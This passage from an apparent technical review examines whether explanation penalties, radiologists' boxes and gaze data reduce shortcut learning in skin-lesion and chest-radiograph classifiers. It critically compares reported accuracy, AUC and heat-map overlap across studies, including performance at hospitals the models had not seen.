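None of the six improved accuracy on images without patches. Accuracy is not very sensitive here, since labeling every lesion benign would give about 81% accuracy if the test set has the same proportion of benign lesions as the archive. A small improvement in ranking, such as the 0.02 gain in AUC that Rieger and colleagues found, might not show up in accuracy, but a large benefit probably would have.

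Highlighting of the patch area in the heat maps fell from 35.2% to 5.4% with CDEP, and almost to zero with the method that penalizes GradCAM directly. But this result depends on how the heat map is computed. Under LIME, which estimates each part's influence by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes, highlighting rose from 63.6% to 67.4% with CDEP.

Friedrich and colleagues take the higher accuracy on patched images as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. The cancers are the same in both test sets, so the gap must come from the benign images. But the network trained without patches in the original experiment also did much better on patched lesions, so such a gap could exist without any reliance on patches.

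Other observations also raise doubts about what the penalties did. After RRR training, a heat map highlighted the dark corners of an image, which the team had not known to be a cue in these data. The masks did not cover these corners, just as they had not covered the rulers in the original experiment.

The other observation comes from images of digits and clothing with artificial gray squares in the corners. The team gave each method useless masks, which marked neither the square nor the object. A method that works by using the information in the masks should gain nothing from these. On the digits, CDEP improved accuracy by 17.8 percentage points with the useless masks and 18.2 with the correct ones. On the clothing, it gained 12.2 points with the useless masks and 18.4 with the correct ones. Much of CDEP's benefit in these tests therefore did not depend on where the masks were. Running the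 same check on the skin images would show whether the small gain there depends on marking the patches.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for benign images without patches, benign images with patches, and cancers. They used the masks that Rieger and colleagues released and split the archive images at random, with 75% for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. Their network was not pretrained and was much smaller than VGG16, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

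The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over three runs. "Perturbation" marks the methods that train on altered versions of the masked pixels. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average of the results for cancers and for benign images without patches.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
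| Group method (tags only) | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Perturbation, step-by-step search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Perturbation, interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Interval bounds and RRR | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Step-by-step search and RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

CDEP greatly reduced false alarms on benign lesions without patches, but the share of cancers it recognized fell from 79.6% to 62.2%. In a test set with about 342 cancers and 1,453 benign lesions without patches, it would raise about 235 fewer false alarms and miss about 60 more cancers.

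If a doctor uses a classifier like this to help decide whether to take a biopsy, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary one, with some discomfort, expense and worry. A missed cancer may go untreated until it has grown or spread, when treatment is harder and less likely to succeed. A clinic would probably not accept one more missed cancer in exchange for avoiding four false alarms.

Worst-group accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious. CDEP raised it to 60.9%, from 55.9% with ordinary training. The best combined method, step-by-step search with RRR, reached 67.5% but took about seven times as long as ordinary training. Every correction in the table recognized fewer cancers than ordinary training did.

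Heo and colleagues caution that their CDEP results are not directly comparable with the original results from Rieger and colleagues, who used a pretrained VGG16 and measured AUC and F1. Heo and colleagues left out pretraining so that all the methods would start equally. CDEP may work better when it only adjusts the last layers of a network that already has useful features.

### Why ignoring the patches can lower every malignancy score

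The last column of the table suggests that CDEP mostly exchanged false alarms for missed cancers. Its average on images without patches was 67.2%, slightly below the 67.8% of ordinary training. Raising the ordinary network's threshold would also have led to fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, without requiring any masks.

The composition of the archive is a likely explanation. Lesions without a patch are malignant 19% of the time, compared with 10.5% for all lesions. A network that uses the patches can learn the higher rate and apply it whenever a patch is absent. A network that ignores them can use only the overall rate, which halves its starting odds of cancer for images without patches. Its malignancy scores for those images then fall, even if it evaluates the lesions as well as before.

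If all the odds fall by the same factor, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUC on these images. Lowering the threshold would then recover the missed cancers but also bring back the false alarms. This could help explain why CDEP hardly changed AUC in one experiment but greatly changed the errors at a fixed threshold in another. Dropping the patched images would avoid the shift, because 19% of the remaining training images are malignant, but Heo and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that baseline.

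The combined method's average of 70.0%, about two points above ordinary training, is a better sign of real improvement. The evidence is not strong, because accuracy on each of the two groups varied by two to seven points between runs. The ordinary network's two error rates were also less balanced, and a different threshold might have raised its average too. AUC on the images without patches, or sensitivity at a matched specificity, would have shown whether the method improved cancer recognition or only shifted the scores.

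### Removing patches from the test images

Heo and colleagues tested more directly whether three of their corrected networks still used the patches. They painted over the patches in benign test images with an average color intended to look like skin. If a network no longer used the patches, its predictions should have barely changed.

Accuracy for the step-by-step perturbation method fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, close to its 65.4% on benign images that never had a patch. It fell from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and RRR. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.5 to 17 points, and the painted area may have disrupted the networks' predictions. Still, drops this large suggest that the networks continued to use the patches despite the correction.

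This seems to conflict with the original experiment, where a network that had never seen patches in training classified patched lesions easily. But the networks, their training and the measures all differed. Patched lesions may well be easier to classify for some other reason, while networks trained on patched images also use the patches as a cue. Running the painting test on a network trained without patched images would help separate the two explanations, because that network cannot have learned to associate patches with benign lesions.

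### Pasting patches beside cancers

The archive has no images of cancers with patches, so none of these tests could show whether a patch makes the network classify a cancer as benign. On images without patches, a penalty can help only indirectly, by getting the network to learn more from the lesion.

Nauta and colleagues trained a standard VGG16 classifier and tested it on edited images. When they pasted colored patches into pictures of malignant lesions, the classifier called significantly more of the cancers benign. They also removed patches from benign images by inpainting, in which software fills a region with plausible surroundings. Together, the two edits showed that the classifier based some of its benign predictions on the patches.

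They then repaired the training data in the same way, replacing the patches with synthetic healthy skin and retraining the classifier. *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"* (2022), the editorial that introduced the study, says that this largely removed the shortcut. (It describes the repair as adding charts to all the images, when the method actually takes them out.)

Like a penalty, inpainting requires the location of each patch, but it uses the location only once, before training. It works with any kind of classifier, requires no attribution method or choice of λ, and keeps the benign lesions that would be lost by dropping images. It is therefore a natural baseline for judging explanation penalties, but neither Heo and colleagues nor Friedrich and colleagues included it.

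Inpainting the patches could introduce a new cue. Only benign images had patches, so only benign images contain inpainted skin, and a network might learn to recognize it. This would probably do less harm in a clinic than the original shortcut, since ordinary photographs contain no inpainting, but it could inflate scores on inpainted test images. Developers could reduce the risk by also inpainting random areas of healthy skin in the malignant images. They could instead paste patches into some malignant training images, so that a patch no longer guarantees a benign label.

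### The 2025 re-test

Ghitu and colleagues compared their R4 method, which penalizes the largest gradient found near each training image, with earlier corrections on the ISIC data, but did not include CDEP. They describe the dataset as noisy, and fewer than half of its images had masks. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation between runs after each worst-group figure.

| Training method | Average of the groups | Worst group |
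|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| Interval bounds | 82.8 | 69.6 ± 11.7 |
| Interval bounds and RRR | 83.3 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

Rand-R4 raised worst-group accuracy by more than 26 points and had the highest average accuracy, the best results for a patch penalty among the experiments described here. This is surprising because random sampling gives the loosest estimate of the worst case. Cert-R4, which has a guaranteed bound, scored lower, but its results varied too much between runs to rule out chance as the explanation.

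RRR improved performance on the worst group but lowered average performance by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that RRR had made the network insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion, and they attribute the method's poor performance to this.

They do not report which group was worst in their main results, so it is unclear whether the corrected networks caught more cancers or raised fewer false alarms. If they used the same three groups as Heo and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy on the other two must have averaged about 97%, which means it made one kind of error about half the time and the other kind rarely. A different threshold could have raised its worst-group accuracy considerably, so part of R4's advantage may come from a better balance between the two kinds of error. R4's higher average is encouraging, but it also depends on the threshold.

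### Training and testing on one archive

In all these experiments, the training and test images came from the same archive. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues held out any clinic's images for testing when they split it. Leaving out patched images makes a test harder, but the other images still contain rulers, dark corners and other traces of their source. Friedrich and colleagues point out that their images show only Europeans with lighter skin, so the results may not apply to other patients.

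The differences between methods are small compared with the losses that can occur at a new site. CDEP's AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of a model trained without the patched images, while the AUC of the pneumonia network trained on two hospital systems fell by more than 0.11 when researchers tested it on a third. Even a reliable advantage within the archive might not carry over to a new clinic, where a cue that no mask covered could matter more. The most informative test would be at a clinic that sometimes places patches beside suspicious lesions, because its images would include cancers with real patches rather than pasted ones.

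## Do radiologists' marks help at hospitals the model has not seen?

In the best test so far, boxes that radiologists drew around disease made a chest classifier much better at finding fractures and nodules at outside hospitals. They made little difference for larger findings, such as an enlarged heart. The study also changed the network and the image size, so the gains may not have come from the boxes alone. Most newer studies that guide a network toward regions marked by experts either didn't test it at a hospital left out of training or leave the size of the gain unclear.

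### Boxes around disease

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, collected 34,501 frontal chest radiographs of 30,561 patients from one institution. Ten radiologists with 4 to 30 years of experience labeled nine findings and drew a box around each lesion. Two of them read every image alongside its written report, and a senior colleague settled disagreements over the boxes. The boxes mark relevant areas, and nobody outlined shortcut cues such as hospital tokens or drains.

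The team trained two models on 28,673 of the images. The label model, which they call CheXNet, learned only whether each finding was present somewhere in the image. The box model, CheXDet, is an object detector, which proposes regions of an image and gives each one a probability for every finding. The team trained it to match the radiologists' boxes and name the right finding inside each one. They then scored each image for each finding by taking the highest probability for that finding among the model's boxes.

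This method probably discourages shortcuts, even though it uses no attribution map or explanation penalty. A token in the corner may help a label model predict a fracture, but it doesn't help a detector locate the broken rib. During training, a region that contains only the token counts as background, so predicting a fracture there raises the loss.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) found that large pretrained networks usually detected pneumothorax when a chest tube was visible and failed when there was none. A tube can indicate that there is a pneumothorax without showing where it is, and the networks outlined the collapsed lung poorly even in images with tubes.

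Boxes don't completely prevent a detector from using shortcuts. Its features for one region also depend on the surrounding image, so the general look of a film from a portable machine could still raise the fracture probability for every rib.

### Similar at home, different elsewhere

On 2,922 test images from the same institution, the two models performed about equally well. When trained on all the data, the label model had an AUC of 0.93 for fracture and the box model had 0.96. For nodules, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.86, and both models had 0.98 for an enlarged heart. Neither model was significantly better for any finding. On a subset of 496 images, both performed about as well as three radiologists.

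Luo and colleagues then tested the models on two outside collections. NIH-Google is a subset of the NIH collection that radiologists working with Google relabeled, with at least three reading each image. (The paper gives its size as 4,376 images in the text but 1,962 in one of its tables.) PadChest comes from a Spanish hospital, and physicians labeled the 24,536 images used here. The table gives AUCs for the two models and two controls, a label model with extra training images from CheXpert and a box model trained on a fifth of the data.

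| Finding | Label model | Label model + CheXpert | Box model, a fifth of the data | Box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH-Google** | | | | |
| Nodule or mass | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| **PadChest** | | | | |
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
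| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Aortic calcification | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The full box model did significantly better than the label model in seven of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in none. The difference was largest for fractures, where the label model's AUC fell from 0.93 on internal data to 0.51 and 0.55 at hospitals it had not seen, which is close to guessing. Internal testing, even against radiologists, did not reveal this weakness.

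The box model also did much worse at hospitals it had not seen. Its AUC for fractures fell from 0.96 where it was trained to 0.67 and 0.78, and its AUC for masses fell from 0.93 to 0.63.

The boxes mostly helped with small findings that can appear almost anywhere in the chest. An enlarged heart and a pleural effusion are large and always in much the same place. The boxes could improve little on these because the label model already had AUCs of 0.91 for an enlarged heart and 0.95 for pleural effusion on PadChest.

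### A fifth of the boxes, or seven times the images

The most persuasive part of the study is a control that compared a second box model, trained on 5,763 images, with the label model, trained on all 28,673. For three findings, one model did better at the home institution and the other did better on PadChest.

| Finding | Home: label model, all data | Home: box model, a fifth | PadChest: label model, all data | PadChest: box model, a fifth |
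|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Mass | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nodule | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The smaller box model clearly did worse than the label model on images from the training hospital, so a better network or more training alone can't explain its advantage in Spain. The label model must have relied more on features that were useful only at the training hospital. Shortcut cues are the most likely explanation, though some of those features could be real signs of disease that look different on another hospital's equipment.

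On PadChest, the model trained with fewer boxes did significantly worse than the label model for an enlarged heart, effusion and aortic calcification.

The model trained with a fifth of the boxes also did better than the full box model for masses, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.63. Five times as many boxes should not make a model worse. The study reports only one training run per model, and its confidence intervals cover only the choice of test images, so a difference of a few hundredths may be due to chance in training. The fracture gains, 0.16 on NIH-Google and 0.23 on PadChest, are much too large to dismiss as chance.

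In the other control, Luo and colleagues tested whether more images could replace the boxes. They added 179,919 CheXpert radiographs to the label model's training set, making it about seven times larger. On internal test data, the model's AUC fell for masses, nodules, tuberculosis and aortic calcification. On PadChest, its AUC for nodules fell from 0.66 to 0.55. They conclude that more training data does not always help.

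This comparison is less fair than it looks, because CheXpert has no separate labels for the four findings that got worse: masses, nodules, tuberculosis and aortic calcification. It has a general label for lung lesions, but the team used only the labels that the two collections share, so the model could learn little or nothing about those four findings from the extra images. Fractures are a better test, because CheXpert does label them. The extra images left the fracture AUC at 0.51 on NIH-Google and raised it from 0.55 to 0.58 on PadChest. This is strong evidence against simply adding more images with labels that software extracted from reports, but it doesn't show what 180,000 images with radiologists' own labels would achieve.

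### What else differed between the two models

The label model was a DenseNet-121 and used images of 512 by 512 pixels. The box model was built on EfficientNet, a newer design, and used images of 768 by 768. On a film 43 cm tall, a 10 mm nodule would span about 12 pixels at the lower resolution and 18 at the higher. The higher resolution should help most with nodules and fractures, where the box model also gained most.

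The equal results at the training hospital don't rule out this explanation, even though a sharper image should help there too. A network that detects fractures poorly can compensate with shortcut cues at that hospital, then fail at others. A larger image might have reduced its reliance on those cues without any boxes.

The study lacks two models that would have helped to separate these effects: an EfficientNet trained on the larger images with only yes-or-no labels, and the original label model with an explanation penalty based on the boxes.

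Boxes could also help by teaching the network what a fracture looks like. A crack in a rib may cover only a few hundred of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, and a yes-or-no label does not show where they are. A model that learns the real sign more easily may rely less on a shortcut, but this is different from learning to ignore a particular cue. A clinic might not care which of the two happened, but the difference matters when deciding whether to ask radiologists to mark fractures or tokens.

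Luo and colleagues did not test any single cue, so it remains unknown which ones the label model used. They show examples of hospital tokens but did not remove, add or swap them. DeGrave and colleagues ran such tests on COVID-19 classifiers. Luo and colleagues believe the box model also learned shortcuts, to a lesser degree, because it too did worse on outside images. That is plausible, though differences in a new hospital's patients and labels can also lower an AUC.

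Their other evidence is how well the models located disease in 880 NIH radiographs on which a radiologist had drawn boxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label model scored 0.08 for an enlarged heart and the box model scored 0.79. The scoring favors the box model, which was trained to draw boxes. The team converted the label model's heat maps into boxes and counted a box as correct only if it overlapped the radiologist's box by more than half, so a heat map that was bright over only the left side of the heart would fail.

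Gains in location scores also didn't match gains in diagnosis. For an enlarged heart, the location score rose almost tenfold, but the AUC on PadChest stayed at 0.91. For nodules, the location score hardly changed (0.31 for the label model and 0.30 for the box model), yet the AUC on PadChest rose by 0.12. Viviano and colleagues likewise found no close link between location and diagnosis with ActDiff and similar methods.

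A classifier with a higher AUC at a new hospital may still not be ready to use there. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it on images from Stanford. Its average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but with thresholds chosen on NIH images, its sensitivity for edema fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Luo and colleagues report only AUCs for classification at the outside sites, so their box model might also need new thresholds to be useful there.

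### Guiding a transformer's attention

Two studies from 2025 come closer to an explanation penalty. Both use a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. These weights form an attention map, and the training loss increases when the map differs from the region experts marked.

*Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used 3,578 images from the NIH collection with boxes and outlines that three radiologists had verified. The network learned to recognize four findings: atelectasis, an enlarged heart, consolidation and effusion. Its loss has two extra terms, one of which compares the attention map for each finding with the radiologists' marks. The other requires no marks and penalizes similarity between the maps for different findings, on the assumption that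 the network should not use the same image patches to recognize an effusion and an enlarged heart.

The team trained each version five times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation on 553 test images.

| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.881 ± 0.003 | 0.682 ± 0.025 |
| Radiologists' marks only | 0.884 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.012 |
| Separate maps only | 0.893 ± 0.010 | 0.676 ± 0.012 |
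| Both | 0.893 ± 0.007 | 0.694 ± 0.019 |

The full method raised AUC by 0.012, but the version without human marks did equally well. The radiologists' marks alone added 0.003, about the same as the variation between runs, and F1 fell slightly. Combining the marks with the other term may have raised F1, but the spread is too wide to be sure.

The paper says the method generalizes better, meaning that the gap between validation and test scores is smaller and the model is more resistant to random noise. Both sets of images came from the NIH collection, so the experiment did not test the model on images from a hospital it had not seen.

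An overlapping group in Bern did test on images from outside institutions. In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, a paper from the 2025 MICCAI medical imaging conference, Luo, Zhou and colleagues trained models on four public collections, using the expert annotations that came with them. (This is not the Luo who led the box study.) The group tested the models for edema and effusion on 134,300 CheXpert images, and for nodules on 247 images from the Japanese JSRT collection.

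Accuracy, AUC, F1 and sensitivity on these outside images, averaged over five runs, were all higher with guidance. The paper presents the comparison only as radar charts, without exact values or any measure of spread, so readers can't judge whether the gains are larger than the variation between runs.

Performance fell when the team replaced the experts' regions with random shapes in random places, which suggests that the location of the marks mattered. In Friedrich and colleagues' artificial tests of CDEP, by contrast, useless masks brought much of the benefit. Even with guidance, the network's attention peaked outside the experts' regions in most images. The share of cases in which it peaked inside the marked region (the hit rate) rose from 3% to 14% for edema and from 11% to 24% for effusion.

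The study mainly examined fairness, measured as the difference in performance between men and women or between age groups. The paper reports improvements in 27 of 30 comparisons, but its table shows 24. Six of those improvements are in hit rates, not in differences between groups, so the gap narrowed in 18 of the remaining 24 comparisons. For AUC, which the paper treats as the most relevant measure, the gap narrowed in three cases and widened in three. Random marks also narrowed the gaps between men and women, so that benefit may not require a radiologist's knowledge of where the disease is.

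### Penalizing heat maps outside the boxes

Two 2026 studies from Missouri State University used VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. Both applied a penalty to GradCAM heat maps, equal to the share of the map's brightest part that falls outside the boxes for a finding.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 models, one for each combination of seven findings, eight versions of the loss and four penalty strengths. As the penalty grew stronger, median accuracy hardly changed, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the results varied more, which suggests that strong penalties reduced accuracy for some findings. This variation is across findings and versions of the loss, so it does not measure how much repeated runs would differ.

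In their second study, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), Faruqui and Dubey trained one network to recognize 14 findings at once and compared each finding's heat map only with the boxes for that finding. If they had compared it with every box, a map for an effusion could have satisfied the penalty by falling on a box around the heart. They tried four network designs, three of them transformers. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty. F1 is pooled over all the findings.

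| Network | Heat map inside boxes: no penalty | With penalty | F1: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% | 62.5% | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 55.1% | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% | 57.0% | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The heat maps moved much closer to the radiologists' boxes, and the weakest penalty produced most of the change. Classification F1 changed much less, rising for three networks and falling for one. These differences are hard to interpret because each network was trained only once per setting. Across the ten penalty strengths, each network's F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as most of the changes in the table.

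Neither study includes another hospital, so the results can't show whether the penalty removed cues specific to the Vietnamese hospitals. The heat map results may also overstate how much the network's use of evidence changed. The team trained and evaluated the network with GradCAM maps, so it could learn to produce better maps without an equally large change in the evidence it uses.

### Where radiologists looked

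An eye tracker can record where an expert looks without anyone having to draw. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of five radiologists and three residents who had each read the same 80 chest radiographs up to nine times. Software darkened the parts of each image that a reader had not looked at, producing 5,685 training images. The team trained networks on these, then trained a new final section on the original images to grade the severity of lung disease.

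The researchers trained each of seven network designs ten times and tested all 70 models on two outside collections without further training. On the first, which had 6,054 COVID-19 studies, training with gaze data from all eight readers raised the mean AUC from 0.688 to 0.730. On the second, 1,938 images from MIMIC-Eye, the mean rose from 0.674 to 0.682, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). AUC varied widely among the gaze-trained models, with standard deviations of 0.118 on the first collection and 0.095 on the second. Transformers generally gained less than CNNs or got worse.

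On average, gaze from a single reader left the AUC unchanged on the first outside collection and lowered it by 0.014 on the second. The radiologist whose recordings had helped most on the home institution's images ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so a developer couldn't have used the internal results to pick the best reader.

It is difficult to attribute the gains to the gaze data because the team trained only the final section of each network in the baseline, but first retrained the whole network when they used gaze. The improvement may therefore come partly from adapting more of the network to chest radiographs, as Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining the whole network on the same 80 images without darkening them, or with random parts darkened, would test this.

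Gaze is also less precise than a box. A radiologist may look at a chest drain for as long as at the lung beside it, and both would then stay visible in the darkened image.

### Marking the artifacts themselves

In all these studies, the marks show where disease is or where experts looked. The most direct test would be to correct a model using clinicians' outlines of the artifacts, then compare it with an uncorrected model at another hospital. A search of arXiv and PubMed found no such trial, but the search was brief and did not cover skin imaging, so one may exist.

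The closest work concerns chest drains. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained an algorithm with annotations inside the images, aiming to improve accuracy and reduce confounding. A later paper, *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, describes an object detector trained partly on manually annotated radiographs of patients lying on their backs. It reports that these images helped reduce a known tendency to mistake drains for pneumothorax. This supports the idea that location marks can weaken a specific shortcut, but the paper describes how the algorithm was developed and does not give a controlled comparison with and without the marks.

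Other researchers have annotated artifacts for different purposes. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) describes 22,012 breast images labeled by hand for skin markers, implants and other objects. The labels tag the images but don't outline the objects.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used drain tags to check whether a vision-language model relied on drains, but they did not try to correct the model. Non-experts had tagged the images that showed pneumothorax, and software had tagged the rest. The team looked closely at five images and found drains in three that were tagged as having none.

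*PCXR-Copilot* (2026) uses the location of artifacts to make signs of fluid in the lungs easier to measure. In children's chest radiographs, a network outlines tubes and other medical devices, and software fills in the outlined areas to suggest what the chest would look like without the devices. Some traces of the devices remain, especially where the outlines miss part of a thin tube. The developers can't check the filled-in areas directly because routine care provides no matching image of the same child without the devices.

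## Does a corrected heat map mean better accuracy at a new hospital?

Viviano and colleagues tested several corrections on chest radiographs and found that a penalty can move a network's heat map onto the right part of an image without improving its diagnoses. They also found that diagnoses can improve under a penalty that leaves the map no better. They had expected networks with better-placed heat maps to do better on new data.

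### Swapping the hospitals

The first task was to recognize an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest in Spain and the NIH in the United States. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest. In the test images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the NIH. Each set had equal numbers of images from the two collections and equal numbers with and without the condition, so the patients without it had the opposite mix.

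A rule that used only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on images like the training ones and 0.10 on the test images. The experiment is therefore a harsh test of whether a network relies on the hospital. Both hospitals supplied training images, so it does not measure accuracy at a new hospital.

The mask for this task was a circle rather than an expert's outline, and everything outside it counted as irrelevant. Viviano and colleagues chose it because earlier networks trained on these collections had often relied on the shoulders, and the average images from the two hospitals differed in areas far from the lungs.

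They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small CNN, ten times with each method. RRR and GradMask penalize gradients outside the circle, while ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of the whole and masked images. An adversarial method also tries to make these representations similar, by training a second network to tell them apart and training the first to prevent this. The last method trains only on masked images.

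To score a heat map, the team selected as many of its brightest pixels as there were pixels in the relevant region. They then divided the area where the selection and the region overlapped by the total area the two covered. A score of 1 means perfect overlap. The table uses gradient-based maps and shows standard deviations across runs. In the "no link" column, both hospitals contributed equally to each class in training and testing.

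| Training method | AUC, link reversed | Map overlap, link reversed | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.63 ± 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |

The link between hospital and disease lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.23. Training on masked images recovered 0.07 of this, GradMask 0.04 and ActDiff 0.03. The first two gains are about twice their standard errors, so they are probably real, but ActDiff's could be due to chance.

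A circle could not have removed most of the shortcut, because it left the whole center of the image available. Zech and colleagues had found that small areas all over an NIH radiograph were enough to identify its source.

RRR's low score is weak evidence against that penalty. An automatic search chose each method's settings, and for RRR it chose a λ of 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so the penalty probably had almost no effect. The search also gave RRR a learning rate less than a tenth of the ordinary network's, which may explain more of the difference.

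Better heat maps did not correspond to higher AUCs. ActDiff and GradMask moved attribution away from the shoulders and greatly increased its overlap with the circle. But training on masked images produced the highest AUC, even though it made the maps brighter over the shoulders.

### Swapping the views

The expert annotations in the second task were boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of pneumonia. The shortcut was the view (front to back or back to front). In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test images 90% had the other. A rule that used only the view would again have a test AUC of about 0.10.

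| Training method | AUC, link reversed | Map overlap with boxes, link reversed | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Masked images only | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| RRR | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

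The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means it relied mostly on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its heat maps overlapped slightly less with the radiologists' boxes than the ordinary network's did. The overlap also fell under the two other ways of computing the maps, from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.08 to 0.04. Averaged over many images, ActDiff's maps appeared to shift toward the lungs, so someone who looked only at the average might have thought the correction had worked as intended.

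GradMask, by contrast, produced the maps that overlapped the boxes most, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. That was still a large change from 0.20, so GradMask apparently stopped the network from ranking patients by view but did not get it to recognize pneumonia in these test images.

Viviano and colleagues also compared overlap with AUC across all the training runs. On their synthetic images of crosses, networks with better overlap had higher AUCs. They found no such relationship in either radiograph task.

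### Why the map and the accuracy can differ

Viviano and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the way a CNN applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. A filter that learned to detect an edge inside the mask also responds to similar edges outside it, so the heat map can be bright over a shoulder even though the network learned its filters from the lungs. This is most likely when the network trains only on masked images, because those images don't show shoulders and the network can't learn to ignore them.

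A shortcut cue can also lie inside the relevant region. The X-ray view affects how large the heart looks and where the shoulder blades appear over the lungs. A network could therefore recognize the view from pixels inside a pneumonia box, and its heat map would look correct.

Overlap with an expert's outline is also an indirect measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with human annotations, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. Overlap scores mix the two. A map can match a radiologist's box perfectly even if the network used something else. Networks with poor overlap can also be reasonably accurate. Without the artificial link, the ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.76 but an overlap of only 0.17 with the boxes.

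A clean heat map may also come from a network that has become less sensitive to everything. For leaf disease diagnosis, Heo and colleagues used masks to mark the background as irrelevant. RRR moved the heat map entirely onto the leaf, but only onto a small part of it, which they attribute to excessive smoothing. When they replaced the background with a uniform color, worst-group accuracy was 68.2% with RRR and 78.5% with step-by-step perturbation, which changes the background pixels directly during training.

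Viviano and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results. They used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data, and the results of some methods varied greatly from run to run. A relationship between heat maps and accuracy might appear with more images or milder shortcuts. Their experiments are good evidence that a better heat map does not prove the classifier has improved, but they do not prove that map quality and accuracy are always unrelated.

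### The cost when there is no shortcut to remove

Developers often don't know how strong a shortcut is, so a correction's effect when the shortcut is weak or absent matters too. Without the artificial link, ActDiff lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60. For an enlarged heart, it lowered the average AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, with very large differences between runs. GradMask and RRR hardly lowered the AUC in either task.

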